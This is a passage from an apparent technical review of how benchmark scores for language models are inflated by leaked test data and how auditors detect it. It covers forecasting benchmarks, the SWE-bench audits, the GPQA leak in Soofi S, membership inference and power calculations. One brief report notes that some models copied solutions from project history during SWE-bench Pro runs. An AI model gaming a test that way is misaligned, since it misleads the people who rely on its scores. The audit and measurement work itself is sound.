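Zhang and Stadie had a better comparison for GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that models submitted before the outcomes were known, including some from two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini. These forecasts can't contain leaked answers. Compared with them, GPT-5.5 had a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

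The two results for GPT-5.5 differ mainly because of the comparison models. MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 could have learned many of the same outcomes from autumn 2025. If they did, subtracting their scores also removes some of GPT-5.5's inflation. Models from different companies also differ more from question to question, which makes the estimate less precise. The two confidence intervals overlap, so the results don't contradict each other.

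The 0.078 jump is good evidence of leakage, but it rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie found jumps of up to 0.048 at dates when no training had ended, and some were statistically significant. The confidence interval therefore probably understates the uncertainty, though all of these false jumps were smaller than the interval's lower end. Moving the assumed cutoff back by 60 days made the jump disappear, but left only 18 questions from before it.

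The archived forecasts for later questions tended to be made closer to the outcome, which could also have distorted the comparison. Limiting them to forecasts made 10 to 75 days ahead raised the jump to 0.108. The researchers chose this range after noticing the problem, and it left only 31 earlier questions.

Jia's estimate of GPT-5.5's effective cutoff is harder to reconcile with the jump. Jia found that the model's recall collapsed after June 2025, while the 60 earlier questions were all settled from September through November. But Jia tested recall of market movements, and the model may have learned more about other news from those months.

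Even if the leak is real, 0.078 can't be used to correct GPT-5.5's overall score, because it covers only questions close to the cutoff and, like the jump in the planted-leak experiment, may include harm after that date.

Zhang and Stadie found the drops on LiveCodeBench at the cutoffs of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same method, and used them as its positive control. GPT-4o's drop was similar with either of two comparison models and after adjusting for difficulty. Claude's drop was no longer quite significant after that adjustment.

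Results for newer models showed that the method can mislead. GPT-5 had a statistically significant "jump" of −11.9 points at its cutoff. The method assumes that the models' scores would change together, but the comparison models had pulled ahead of GPT-5 on the later problems. An equally large failure of this assumption in the other direction would have looked like strong evidence of leakage.

### Models trained only on older text

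Researchers can avoid the problem by training a model only on text from before the as-of date. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built two series of such models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with a version of each for every year from 1999 to 2024. They trained the first versions on seven billion tokens of text published before 2000 and added another year of text for each later version.

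To check for leaks, the team asked each ChronoBERT version to fill in the name of the president inaugurated after a given election. No version whose training data ended before a new president's election named that person. The 2020 version did name Donald Trump for the 2024 election, but he was already president when its training data ended. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) reports a similar check on later ChronoGPT models. These models correctly completed 76 of 80 prompts about major events from before their cutoffs and none of 76 about later events.

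He and colleagues tested how much hindsight helps predict share prices from news. For each year from 2008 to 2023, they used the previous year's ChronoBERT to convert headlines into numbers, and a statistical model to predict the next day's returns from those numbers. They measured the resulting portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much returns vary. The ratio was 4.80 with ChronoBERT and 4.90 with Llama 3.1, a much larger model trained on text up to 2023. The difference was not statistically significant.

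He et al. conclude that hindsight matters little in this task. That is reasonable for ChronoBERT, since Llama was larger and had later knowledge but scored only slightly higher. But ChronoGPT's 4.48 was significantly below Llama's score, and the experiment can't show whether that gap came from hindsight or ability. The experiment also used the models only to convert headlines into numbers. A model asked directly whether a share will rise has more opportunity to use what it remembers.

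Comparing versions of the same model reduces the problem of unequal ability. *DatedGPT* (2026) reports such a test for several date-limited models, again by trading on news. One model's portfolio returned 0.283% on average, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.20, when each year's trades used a version trained only on text from before that year. Using the latest version for every year raised these figures to 0.330% and 3.65. Some of the gain may come from the latest version's familiarity with newer companies and vocabulary rather than from remembered prices, but an investor at the time would not have had that knowledge either.

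These models are too small to stand in for leading commercial ones. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes versions with up to four billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, whose language ability comes close to that of Gemma-3-4B and the original LLaMA-7B. Using one as the control for a leading model would risk the weak-control error. Training a date-limited copy of the leading model would avoid this error but be very expensive, and outsiders don't have the developer's data or methods.

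The dates of the training text can also be wrong. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that produces the phrase "Digitized by Google" because scanning had added modern text to the old documents.

A date-limited model can also receive later information from other parts of the system. Many systems use an encoder, a model that converts text into numbers, to find relevant documents. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) points out that a backtest is protected only if the encoder's training also stopped before the as-of date. This leaves little earnings-call text to train on. An encoder with a 2010 cutoff has only 0.3 billion tokens of calls, while general encoders learn from hundreds of billions of tokens.

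### Comparing forecasts with what the model remembers

Another approach checks whether an existing model's forecasts work better for outcomes it has memorized. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) first gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They added the probabilities of "up" and "down" to get a recall score between 0 and 1.

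On 28 July 2020, for example, Kodak announced a large government loan, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. Given only the company and the date of the rise, the model assigned a probability of about 99.99% to "up". If the model predicts a rise when a backtest shows it the loan headline, the prediction may reflect memory more than judgement.

The researchers then had the model rate 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for the share price. A regression estimated how well the ratings predicted the next day's return at different recall scores:

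effect of a one-step better rating = 0.141% + 0.162% × recall score

A one-step better rating went with a return 0.141 percentage points higher when the model recalled nothing, and 0.303 points higher when its recall was fully confident. The extra 0.162 points is the sign of leakage, and it was statistically significant. In a second test, which used earnings calls to predict company investment, the forecasts also worked better when recall was high, though the result was only just significant (t = 2.01).

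One objection is that the model probably remembers dramatic days best, and headlines may predict larger price movements on those days even without help from the model's memory. The regression controls for differences between companies and between dates, but not for days that were dramatic for one particular company. Gao and colleagues do show that the memories contain real information, since the direction the model remembered predicted returns without any headline, though only on dates with above-average recall.

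After the model's December 2023 cutoff, its recall scores fell almost to zero, as they should if they measure memory. The link between recall and forecasting was also no longer significant, but this adds little evidence because a regression can't detect the effect of recall when recall scores hardly vary.

The headline ratings predicted returns better after the cutoff. In 2024, a rating one step better went with a return 0.436 points higher, compared with an average of 0.21 points in the earlier period. An auditor who looked only for a drop in performance would have found nothing suspicious.

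The test shows whether remembered outcomes are affecting the forecasts, but not how much they inflate the results. The researchers report that raising the recall score by one standard deviation strengthens the headline effect by about 32%. This doesn't mean 32% of the model's apparent skill comes from memory. The method needs few resources and works on any model whose answer probabilities are available.

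### Dating the reasons for a forecast

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for later information in the reasons a model gives. Their program splits the explanation into separate claims and searches for the date when each became public. It also reruns the model with different combinations of claims to estimate how much each one affects the forecast, using a method from game theory called Shapley values. The leakage rate is:

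leakage rate = influence of claims from after the as-of date ÷ influence of all claims

Suppose a forecast rests on three claims with influences of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the second is too recent. The leakage rate is 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 30%. Counting claims equally would give 33%, even if only the third had leaked.

The team tested three models on 2,769 questions. Without web search, the average leakage rate was 0.2% to 0.6% on the 827 questions settled after all the models' cutoffs, so the method rarely raises false alarms. On the 1,942 older questions, the rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B. Adding a date-filtered web search raised the rate on the newer questions to 16.7% to 18.5%, which supports El Lahib and colleagues' finding that these filters let later pages through.

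The team also built a forecasting system that removes claims it identifies as too recent, and compared it with ordinary date-filtered search on three tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a random ranking of the shares would score 0.5 on average.

| Task | Leakage rate, ordinary search → claims removed | Score, ordinary search → claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking shares during the Covid-19 crash and recovery | 73.3% → 12.2% | 0.724 → 0.613 |
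| Predicting basketball salaries | 61.7% → 12.8% | 0.889 → 0.695 |
| Predicting US Supreme Court rulings | 32.5% → 5.9% | 0.835 → 0.818 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the lost points as inflation. This is plausible for the share rankings, because the as-of date was 1 December 2019 and nobody could have anticipated the pandemic. But the filter may also remove legitimate information. For example, it treats a vague date such as "2023" as 31 December, so it could reject a fact that had been public since January.

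A high leakage rate doesn't guarantee a high score. Without search, the model's leakage rate on basketball salaries was 58.5% and its score was 0.635. The filtered system had a much lower leakage rate and a better score, 0.695, because it could look up comparable older contracts. The method can miss a leak if the model has memorized the outcome but its explanation cites only older facts.

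## Looking for direct traces of memorised answers

A score drop after the training cutoff is only indirect evidence of contamination, because harder questions or outdated knowledge could also cause it. An auditor can therefore also look for the test items themselves in the training data or the model's output. If a model can reproduce from memory a repair that appeared only after the as-of date, neither of those other causes can explain it. Such a trace shows that the model was exposed to the item, but not how much this raised its score.

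| Check | Access needed | What it misses | What causes false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training data | Rephrased or translated items | Common phrases and shared sources |
| Reproduction | Ability to prompt the model | Items the model knows but does not recite | Good guesses and hints in the prompt |
| Order of items | The probability the model assigns to a given text | Rare, reordered or rephrased copies | Tests whose order follows a pattern |
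| Membership inference | Usually the same probabilities | Most texts the model saw only once | Differences in date or style |

### Searching the training data

An overlap search splits each test item into short runs of words and looks for the same runs in the training data. Developers can do this before training a model. Outsiders can do it only if the training data are public, which rules out the leading commercial models.

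A match between a benchmark and a model's training data does not always mean contamination. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, give the example of SQuAD, a reading test that uses passages from Wikipedia. A search will find those passages in the training data of any model trained on Wikipedia, even if the questions and answers are absent.

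Unrelated documents also share a lot of wording. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) examined documents held out of the Pile, a public collection of training text. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out biomedical papers also appeared in the training portion, as did 77% of those in computer code. An auditor who sets a low overlap threshold will therefore flag clean items, but a high threshold will miss edited copies.

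### Asking the model to recite

An auditor who lacks the training data can give the model part of a benchmark item and ask for the rest. This needs only ordinary access to the model, but as Oren and colleagues note, it works only if memorisation is strong enough to show up in the output. Weaker memorisation may still raise the model's score, even if the model fails to reproduce the answer.

A model could also recite an answer correctly by guessing. A one-line repair may be obvious, but an odd comment or an arbitrary variable name is much harder to guess. The auditor also has to check when the recited text first became public, because remembering text from before the as-of date is legitimate.

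### Preferring the published order

Oren and colleagues devised a test with a known rate of false alarms. In many benchmarks the order of the questions is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. A model that memorised the file may do so.

The auditor divides the benchmark into blocks of consecutive questions, such as 50 blocks of 20. For each block, the auditor calculates:

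difference = log-probability of the published order − average log-probability of shuffled orders

A statistical test then checks whether the average difference is above zero.

As a positive control, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text containing ten planted test sets. They detected every set that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In a follow-up with fewer copies, detection became reliable at about four. In the *Hubble* experiment, so few copies raised a larger model's accuracy, so a leak too small for the ordering test to detect could still add a few points to a model's score.

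Four public models showed little sign of contamination on the test. The strongest evidence of contamination was for Mistral-7B on an easy science benchmark (p = 0.001), which the researchers treat as borderline because they had run many comparisons. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, used the same test on models of about seven billion parameters and found contamination in all of them except the base version of Gemma.

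The guarantee about false alarms fails if the order of the questions follows a pattern, such as similar questions being next to each other. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, because the method flagged them for models that should not have seen them. Benchmark developers could prevent this by shuffling the questions before publication and saying so.

### Why membership inference is close to guessing

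Membership inference methods estimate whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest relies on the model assigning a higher probability to text it was trained on. Others compare that probability with a second model's, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.

Researchers usually measure success by AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1. Duan and colleagues tried five methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile. No method reached 0.6 on any type of text except computer code.

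They suggest two reasons. The first is that developers usually train a large model on its data about once, so a single document leaves little trace among billions of others. The methods worked better on models trained on the same data several times. The second is that an unseen document can consist largely of phrases that appear elsewhere in the training data, which blurs the boundary between seen and unseen text.

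Earlier studies had reported AUCs above 0.7, but many took the training texts from before the model's cutoff and the unseen texts from after it. Duan and colleagues recreated this mistake with Wikipedia articles. The best method had an AUC of 0.579 when both groups came from the same period, but 0.796 when the training articles came from before March 2020 and the unseen articles from August 2023 or later. The newer articles contained new names and subjects, so the method was partly detecting the articles' age.

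Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, demonstrated the problem without using a language model. They trained a simple classifier on word counts and found strong differences between the "seen" and "unseen" texts in all six datasets they examined. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) also concludes that membership tests had been separating texts by time period. Validating a membership test with texts from before and after the cutoff therefore has the same weakness as the dated comparison.

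More computing power helps only a little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models on different samples of the same data so they could compare models trained with and without a given text. Their attacks had AUCs of 0.547 to 0.699 on models trained for one pass over the data at the standard ratio of data to model size. The largest of these models had about a billion parameters, and no outside auditor could train even a few copies of a leading commercial model.

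Benchmark questions may be easier to detect than ordinary documents because websites often copy them. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) argues that membership inference becomes useful on much longer texts, where many weak signals add up. But small edits can hide a copy. Duan and colleagues replaced one random token in each training text, and a threshold that flagged 10% of unseen texts flagged fewer than 1% of the altered ones.

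*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) evaluated ten detection methods and found that later reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, can also hide contamination.

### Naming the faulty file in SWE-bench Verified

Commercial models rarely provide the probabilities that these tests need, so *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) examined the models' answers instead. Ten models were given the project's name and the text of a bug report, without any code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it matched any file changed in the real fix.

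OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 76% on SWE-bench Verified. The table compares this with its results on other tasks and with its score after the team removed reports that mentioned the file or included import statements.

| Source of the tasks | All reports | Reports without such clues |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Newer reports from three of the same projects | 59% | 50% |
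| Early reports from two other popular projects | 52% | 46% |
| RefactorBench, which asks for code to be reorganised | 43% | 42% |
| A C# version of SWE-bench | 30% | 18% |

o3 could have scored 76% without memorising the repairs. A programmer who knows Django well could often name the file from a bug report, and the project's layout was public before the repair. The 17-point gap between Verified and the newer reports is better evidence of memorisation, because both sets of reports come from projects the model was trained on.

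Part of that gap could have other causes. Human reviewers removed vague tasks when building SWE-bench Verified, so its reports may be clearer than the newer ones. The newer reports also cover only three of the 12 projects, and those projects' files may have changed since the model's training. However, the gap would understate the effect of memory if the models had also seen some of the newer reports, which postdate the original benchmark but not every model's training cutoff. The last two comparisons are less useful because RefactorBench's instructions average 15 tokens, against 451 for the bug reports, and the C# tasks use another programming language.

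Liang and colleagues also deleted the functions that each repair had changed and asked the models to write them from the bug report and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that matched the repaired code. For Claude Opus 4, the share was 35.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.3% on the newer tasks from the same projects.

Most of this match may come from legitimate memory, because Opus 4's answers also matched 28.8% of sequences in the faulty version of the code, which was public before the repair. The match with the repaired version was 6.2 points higher, but any model that fixed the bug correctly would be expected to show some of that difference.

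Neither test measures how much memorisation inflates benchmark scores. In the normal benchmark, an agent can search the project for the faulty file, so remembering the file's name may save time without changing the result.

### OpenAI's probe for memorised repairs

OpenAI became suspicious of SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. These tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, but the inflation could be smaller, because some of the successes could have been lucky guesses, or larger, because memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks.

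In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the description, the original repair and the tests for each task. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details, and could change its approach after each reply. A separate model judged how much new information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions.

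The published examples vary in strength. In one, GPT-5.2 received a hint that the software "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It reproduced the exact condition from the repair, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention.

Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment word for word. That comment and the code below it were in Astropy before the repair, which deleted them. The model had clearly seen the project's code, but the test gives an agent that code anyway.

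Gemini was given only the task identifier, yet its answer included the new rule for valid usernames that the repair introduced. This is stronger evidence of a leak.

OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks on which it found strong contamination. It also did not report a control test on repairs made after the models' training cutoffs, which would have shown how often a good guess is mistaken for memorisation. A similar check on SWE-bench Pro found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete repair.

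OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and urged other developers to stop reporting them too. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

Unlike leaked answers, which usually inflate a score, faulty tests usually lower it. OpenAI reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks for faults and found that 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation of the fix. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used a different name would fail. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for features that were not in the description. In one case, the original fix had repaired three bugs, but the description covered only one.

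Faulty tasks and remembered answers can distort the same score. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks have hidden requirements, and two equally capable models each solve 64 of the other 80. The first model has seen no answers, fails all 20 faulty tasks and scores 64%. The second remembers the hidden requirements for ten of them and scores 74%. Memory has inflated the second model's score by ten points, but that score is still below the 80% that both models get on the fair tasks. Removing the faulty tasks would correct both scores here, but it would not remove inflation from remembered answers to fair tasks.

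OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, looked for faulty tasks rather than memorised answers. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a parallel review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

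| Fault | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the task does not specify | Too low |
| The description leaves out a requirement | Too low |
| The description points to the wrong behaviour | Too low |
| Tests check too little, so incomplete repairs pass | Too high |

The best pass rate had already reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. They considered inadequate tests the main fault in about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with other faults.

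Those passes do not prove contamination. Some tasks may be unfair but still solvable, and a model can sometimes infer a missing requirement from nearby code. It could also have memorised the fix or found it during the run. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an AI testing firm, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the project history.

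A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because they required exact class names that a model could only guess or remember. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

### Rephrased GPQA questions in public training data

In July 2026, people who examined the training data for Soofi S, an open German and English model, found rephrased questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the leak, which also included machine translations into German.

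The team meant to use only practice questions from 25 benchmarks. Its program selected files labelled "train", but GPQA has no practice set, and Hugging Face gives GPQA's test questions that label by default. The same mistake let in three other benchmarks, which the team had not used to evaluate the model.

The leak was not visible in the scores during training. In the last main phase, when the model was trained on the leaked questions, its score on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the test, rose from 32.3 to 43.4. But the rise was gradual, and scores on other tests rose by similar amounts or more. Accuracy rose by 9.0 points on a set of science and mathematics questions and by 18.3 points on a coding test.

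Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in their comparison. They now check each dataset against a list of approved training files and search the final data for text that overlaps with their tests. The list addresses the cause directly, but the overlap search would be less likely to catch another leak like this one, because rephrased and translated questions may share few exact phrases with the originals.

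The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) quotes project members who see the discovery as a success for open data. Outsiders could not have found the questions this way in a model with secret training data, and the gradual rise in the score would have given them little reason to look.

The size of the inflation is still unknown, because the 11.1-point rise includes whatever the model learned legitimately during the same phase. Soofi S had also scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA-Diamond than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same design, but the two models' training data differed in many other ways that could explain the gap. To measure the inflation directly, the team would have to repeat the training phase without the leaked questions and compare the two scores.

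## What an audit that finds no inflation shows

An audit can fail to find inflation because the score is sound or because the audit was too small to detect the inflation. A result that is "not significant" does not distinguish between the two. According to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026), reading such results as "no effect" is one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature.

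Suppose an audit estimates inflation at 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6 to 14. The interval includes zero, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. But 8 points is as far from the estimate as zero is, so the data fit an inflation of 8 points just as well as no inflation.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

The power of an audit is the chance that it gives a significant result when the score really is inflated by a given amount. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest inflation at which the audit reaches that power:

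minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard error

The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the auditor repeated the audit with new items of the same kind. To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true inflation were exactly that large, about half of all audits would miss it by chance. For 80% of audits to detect it, the true inflation has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 standard errors in total.

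Suppose an auditor compares a model's accuracy on 200 items from before its training cutoff with its accuracy on 200 later ones, and both are close to 60%. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.049, or 4.9 points

The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times the standard error of 4.9 points, or about 14 points. If the true inflation were 5 points, the audit would have about a 17% chance of detecting it. If it did, the estimate would be too high, because it has to reach 9.6 points to be significant.

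To detect 5 points with 80% power, the auditor needs 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (2.8 / 0.05)², or about 1,500 items on each side. An uneven split also reduces power. With 60 items on one side and 340 on the other, the total is still 400, but the minimum detectable effect rises to 19 points. Auditors often face this problem because few items are newer than a recent model.

Subtracting the change in a clean control model's score adds that model's random variation to the estimate. Since both models answer the same questions, the auditor can reduce this variation by analyzing the difference between their scores on each question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. In the example, if the control is also about 60% accurate, the minimum detectable effect stays at 14 points when the correlation between the two models' results is 0.5, but rises to 17 when it is 0.2.

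When a model's answers vary, asking each question several times helps an audit detect smaller differences. In a hypothetical comparison of two models on 198 questions, Miller calculates that taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The auditor has to average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error. Treating repeated answers as independent makes the standard error too small, and *evalci*, a software library for comparing models, has a correction for this (*evalci* (2026)).

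Testing many models makes inflation harder to detect if the auditor corrects for the higher chance of a false alarm. With nine models, the strictest step of a common correction raises the minimum detectable effect in the example from 14 to about 18 points.

### Items from the same source or month

These calculations treat every item as independent. But a single surprising election can settle a dozen forecasting questions, and a model that misjudges it will get most of them wrong together. If items come in equal groups, the variance grows by this factor:

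1 + (items per group − 1) × correlation within a group

Suppose the 200 items on each side come from ten months, with 20 items a month and a correlation of 0.05 within each month. The variance is then multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 1.95, about 1.4, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 14 to 19 points.

With ten months on each side and this correlation, adding questions from the same months cannot lower the minimum detectable effect below about 14 points, the same as for 200 independent questions. To detect a smaller effect, the auditor would need questions from more months, which would also increase the difference in recency between the two sides.

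The correction can be much larger on real tests. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. The correct standard error was 3.05 times as large as the one calculated as if the questions were independent. On MGSM, which has the same math problems in several languages, it was 1.88 times as large.

The formula with 2.8 is too optimistic when there are few groups. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) uses simulation to estimate power for the average outcome because its experiment had only 12 groups, and standard formulas would have substantially overstated power. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested AI code editing on 36 tasks, and the minimum detectable effect for one model was 34.9 points. The test could therefore neither establish nor rule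 out an effect of 27.6 points, which would matter a great deal in practice.

### How much Zhang and Stadie's tests could detect

Zhang and Stadie give a minimum detectable effect for each of their null results on forecasting questions. Each is 2.8 times the standard error, adjusted for questions that shared a source and month. The table lists these effects beside the upper end of each 95% confidence interval, all in Brier score units.

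| Test | Model | Minimum detectable effect | Upper end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at the cutoff | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.077 | 0.055 |
| Jump at the cutoff | Kimi K2.6 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| Jump at the cutoff | GPT-5.4 | 0.098 | 0.007 |
| Jump at the cutoff | GPT-5.5 | 0.053 | 0.070 |
| Matched control | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.098 | 0.074 |
| Matched control | Kimi K2.6 | 0.047 | 0.010 |
| Matched control | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.062 | just below 0 |
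| Matched control | GLM-4.7 | 0.052 | −0.002 |
| Matched control | MiniMax-M3 | 0.046 | 0.026 |

Even the smallest of these minimum detectable effects is nearly three times the 0.017 difference between superforecasters and the best AI systems on ForecastBench. A leak could therefore change whether superforecasters or AI systems appear to forecast better without any of these tests detecting it. In the planted-leak experiment, 16 documents that revealed the outcome improved the score by only about 0.04.

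The minimum detectable effect is the smallest inflation that a test of that size would usually find, so it is most useful for deciding whether to run the test. The upper end of the interval is the most inflation still compatible with the data the auditor collected. For GPT-5.4 it is only 0.007 because the estimate happened to be well below zero.

These upper limits are only as reliable as the comparison models. If the audited model's legitimate advantage over GPT-5, the matched control, grew by just 0.005 a month, that growth would hide about 0.05 of inflation, because the earlier and later questions are 9.5 months apart on average. Zhang and Stadie measured these trends on questions that neither model could have seen. For DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M3, the measurements were too imprecise to exclude a trend of that size. The measurements also covered only questions from late February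 2026 onward, and the trends may have been different around July 2025, the dividing point between the earlier and later questions.

More questions would not help the matched-control test find a leak that raised Qwen's scores equally before and after July 2025. Suppose Qwen's honest loss would have been 0.20 in both periods, and leaks lowered it to 0.16 in both. If the control's loss also stays the same, the calculation is:

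estimated inflation = (0.16 − 0.16) − (change in control, 0) = 0

The true inflation is 0.04, but the test compares only changes. Zhang and Stadie moved the dividing date in 30-day steps, up to 180 days in either direction, and never found significant positive inflation. Moving the date would not reveal an evenly spread leak, because every date they tried was within the period that Qwen's training data may cover.

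### Testing whether inflation is small enough

An auditor who wants to support a score needs evidence that any inflation is too small to matter. In equivalence testing, the auditor chooses the largest tolerable inflation before collecting the data, then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the inflation lies below that limit.

The general method checks both an upper and a lower limit. Tomek and colleagues explain that a test at the 5% level corresponds to a 90% interval, which leaves 5% at each end. An auditor concerned only about inflated scores needs just the upper limit, but a lower limit is still useful because a strongly negative estimate may mean something is wrong with the audit.

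The tolerance depends on the claim. If a model leads its nearest rival by 6 points and the rival's score is accurate, inflation below 6 points cannot reverse their order. If the claim is that the model solves at least 70% of problems, the tolerance is the difference between its score and 70%. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting such limits in advance. Otherwise an auditor can look at the interval and pick a tolerance just above its upper end.

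The table applies a tolerance of 0.05 to three of Zhang and Stadie's results, only as an illustration because they did not set a tolerance. It uses their 95% intervals, which makes passing slightly harder than with 90% intervals.

| Comparison | 95% interval for inflation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 with a matched control | −0.058 to 0.010 | Passes |
| GPT-5.5 with archived forecasts | 0.057 to 0.124 | Fails |
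| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a matched control | −0.063 to 0.074 | Inconclusive |

A conventional significance test would put Kimi and Qwen in the same category, since neither has statistically significant inflation. The equivalence test separates them because Qwen's inflation could be zero but could also be well above the tolerance.

Kimi's pass shows less than the table suggests. Its stated cutoff is April 2025, but the earlier group of questions runs from January until the July dividing date. Some of those questions were therefore probably not in its training data, which lowers the average inflation for the group. Inflation on the questions from before April could be higher.

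A score can also pass the audit even if its inflation is statistically significant. If the interval for the inflation runs from 0.4 to 1.6 points and the tolerance is 3, the leak is probably real but too small to affect the claim.

Small audits usually don't pass, even when the score isn't inflated. With 200 independent items on each side, as in the earlier example, the 90% interval extends about 8 points above the estimate. To pass with a tolerance of 5 points, the estimate must therefore be −3 or lower. If there is no inflation, the chance of that is about 27%. Raising it to 80% takes about 1,200 items on each side.

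### Checks of unknown sensitivity

Power calculations assume that the method responds to leaks, and a positive control tests that assumption. Zhang and Stadie's search for jumps worked both on LiveCodeBench and on their planted leak, so its failure to find a jump elsewhere is some evidence against a large leak. It is little evidence against small ones, since the LiveCodeBench drops were about 9 percentage points.

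A check without a positive control is harder to interpret. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, used 347 tasks to test a forecasting method in which a language model judges each piece of evidence separately and a formula combines the judgements. They allowed only evidence from before each task's "freeze time", the as-of date. To look for leaks, they compared the timestamp of every retrieved page in the evidence they audited with the freeze time. They also used rules of thumb to search for wording that seemed to come from after the event or that revealed the answer. They found no violations and no suspected cases.

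Chen and colleagues do not report testing this audit on pages with known leaks, so the share of leaks it would have caught is unknown. It would probably have missed some, because El Lahib and colleagues found pages with incorrect dates and old articles with newer sidebars, and a timestamp check would accept both. The search for suspicious wording might catch some of these pages, but a plain statement of a later fact may not look suspicious.

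If the evidence contained ten leaked pages and the audit had a 20% chance of catching each one, it would miss all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). That chance would be higher if the pages shared a feature that the rules did not cover, because the audit would then tend to miss them together.

The freeze times also give less protection for 190 of the tasks, which came from GAIA and BrowseComp, two sets of questions with fixed answers. For these, Chen and colleagues based the freeze time on the version of the benchmark they used. A page containing the test answers would pass the timestamp check if it was published before then. They also chose models whose knowledge cutoffs came before the freeze times, but a model could still have learned an answer that was public before its cutoff.

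Leaks would probably affect the absolute scores more than the main result, which is that the new method usually beats asking the model for a forecast directly. Both approaches used the same models and evidence, so a leaked page would tend to help both.

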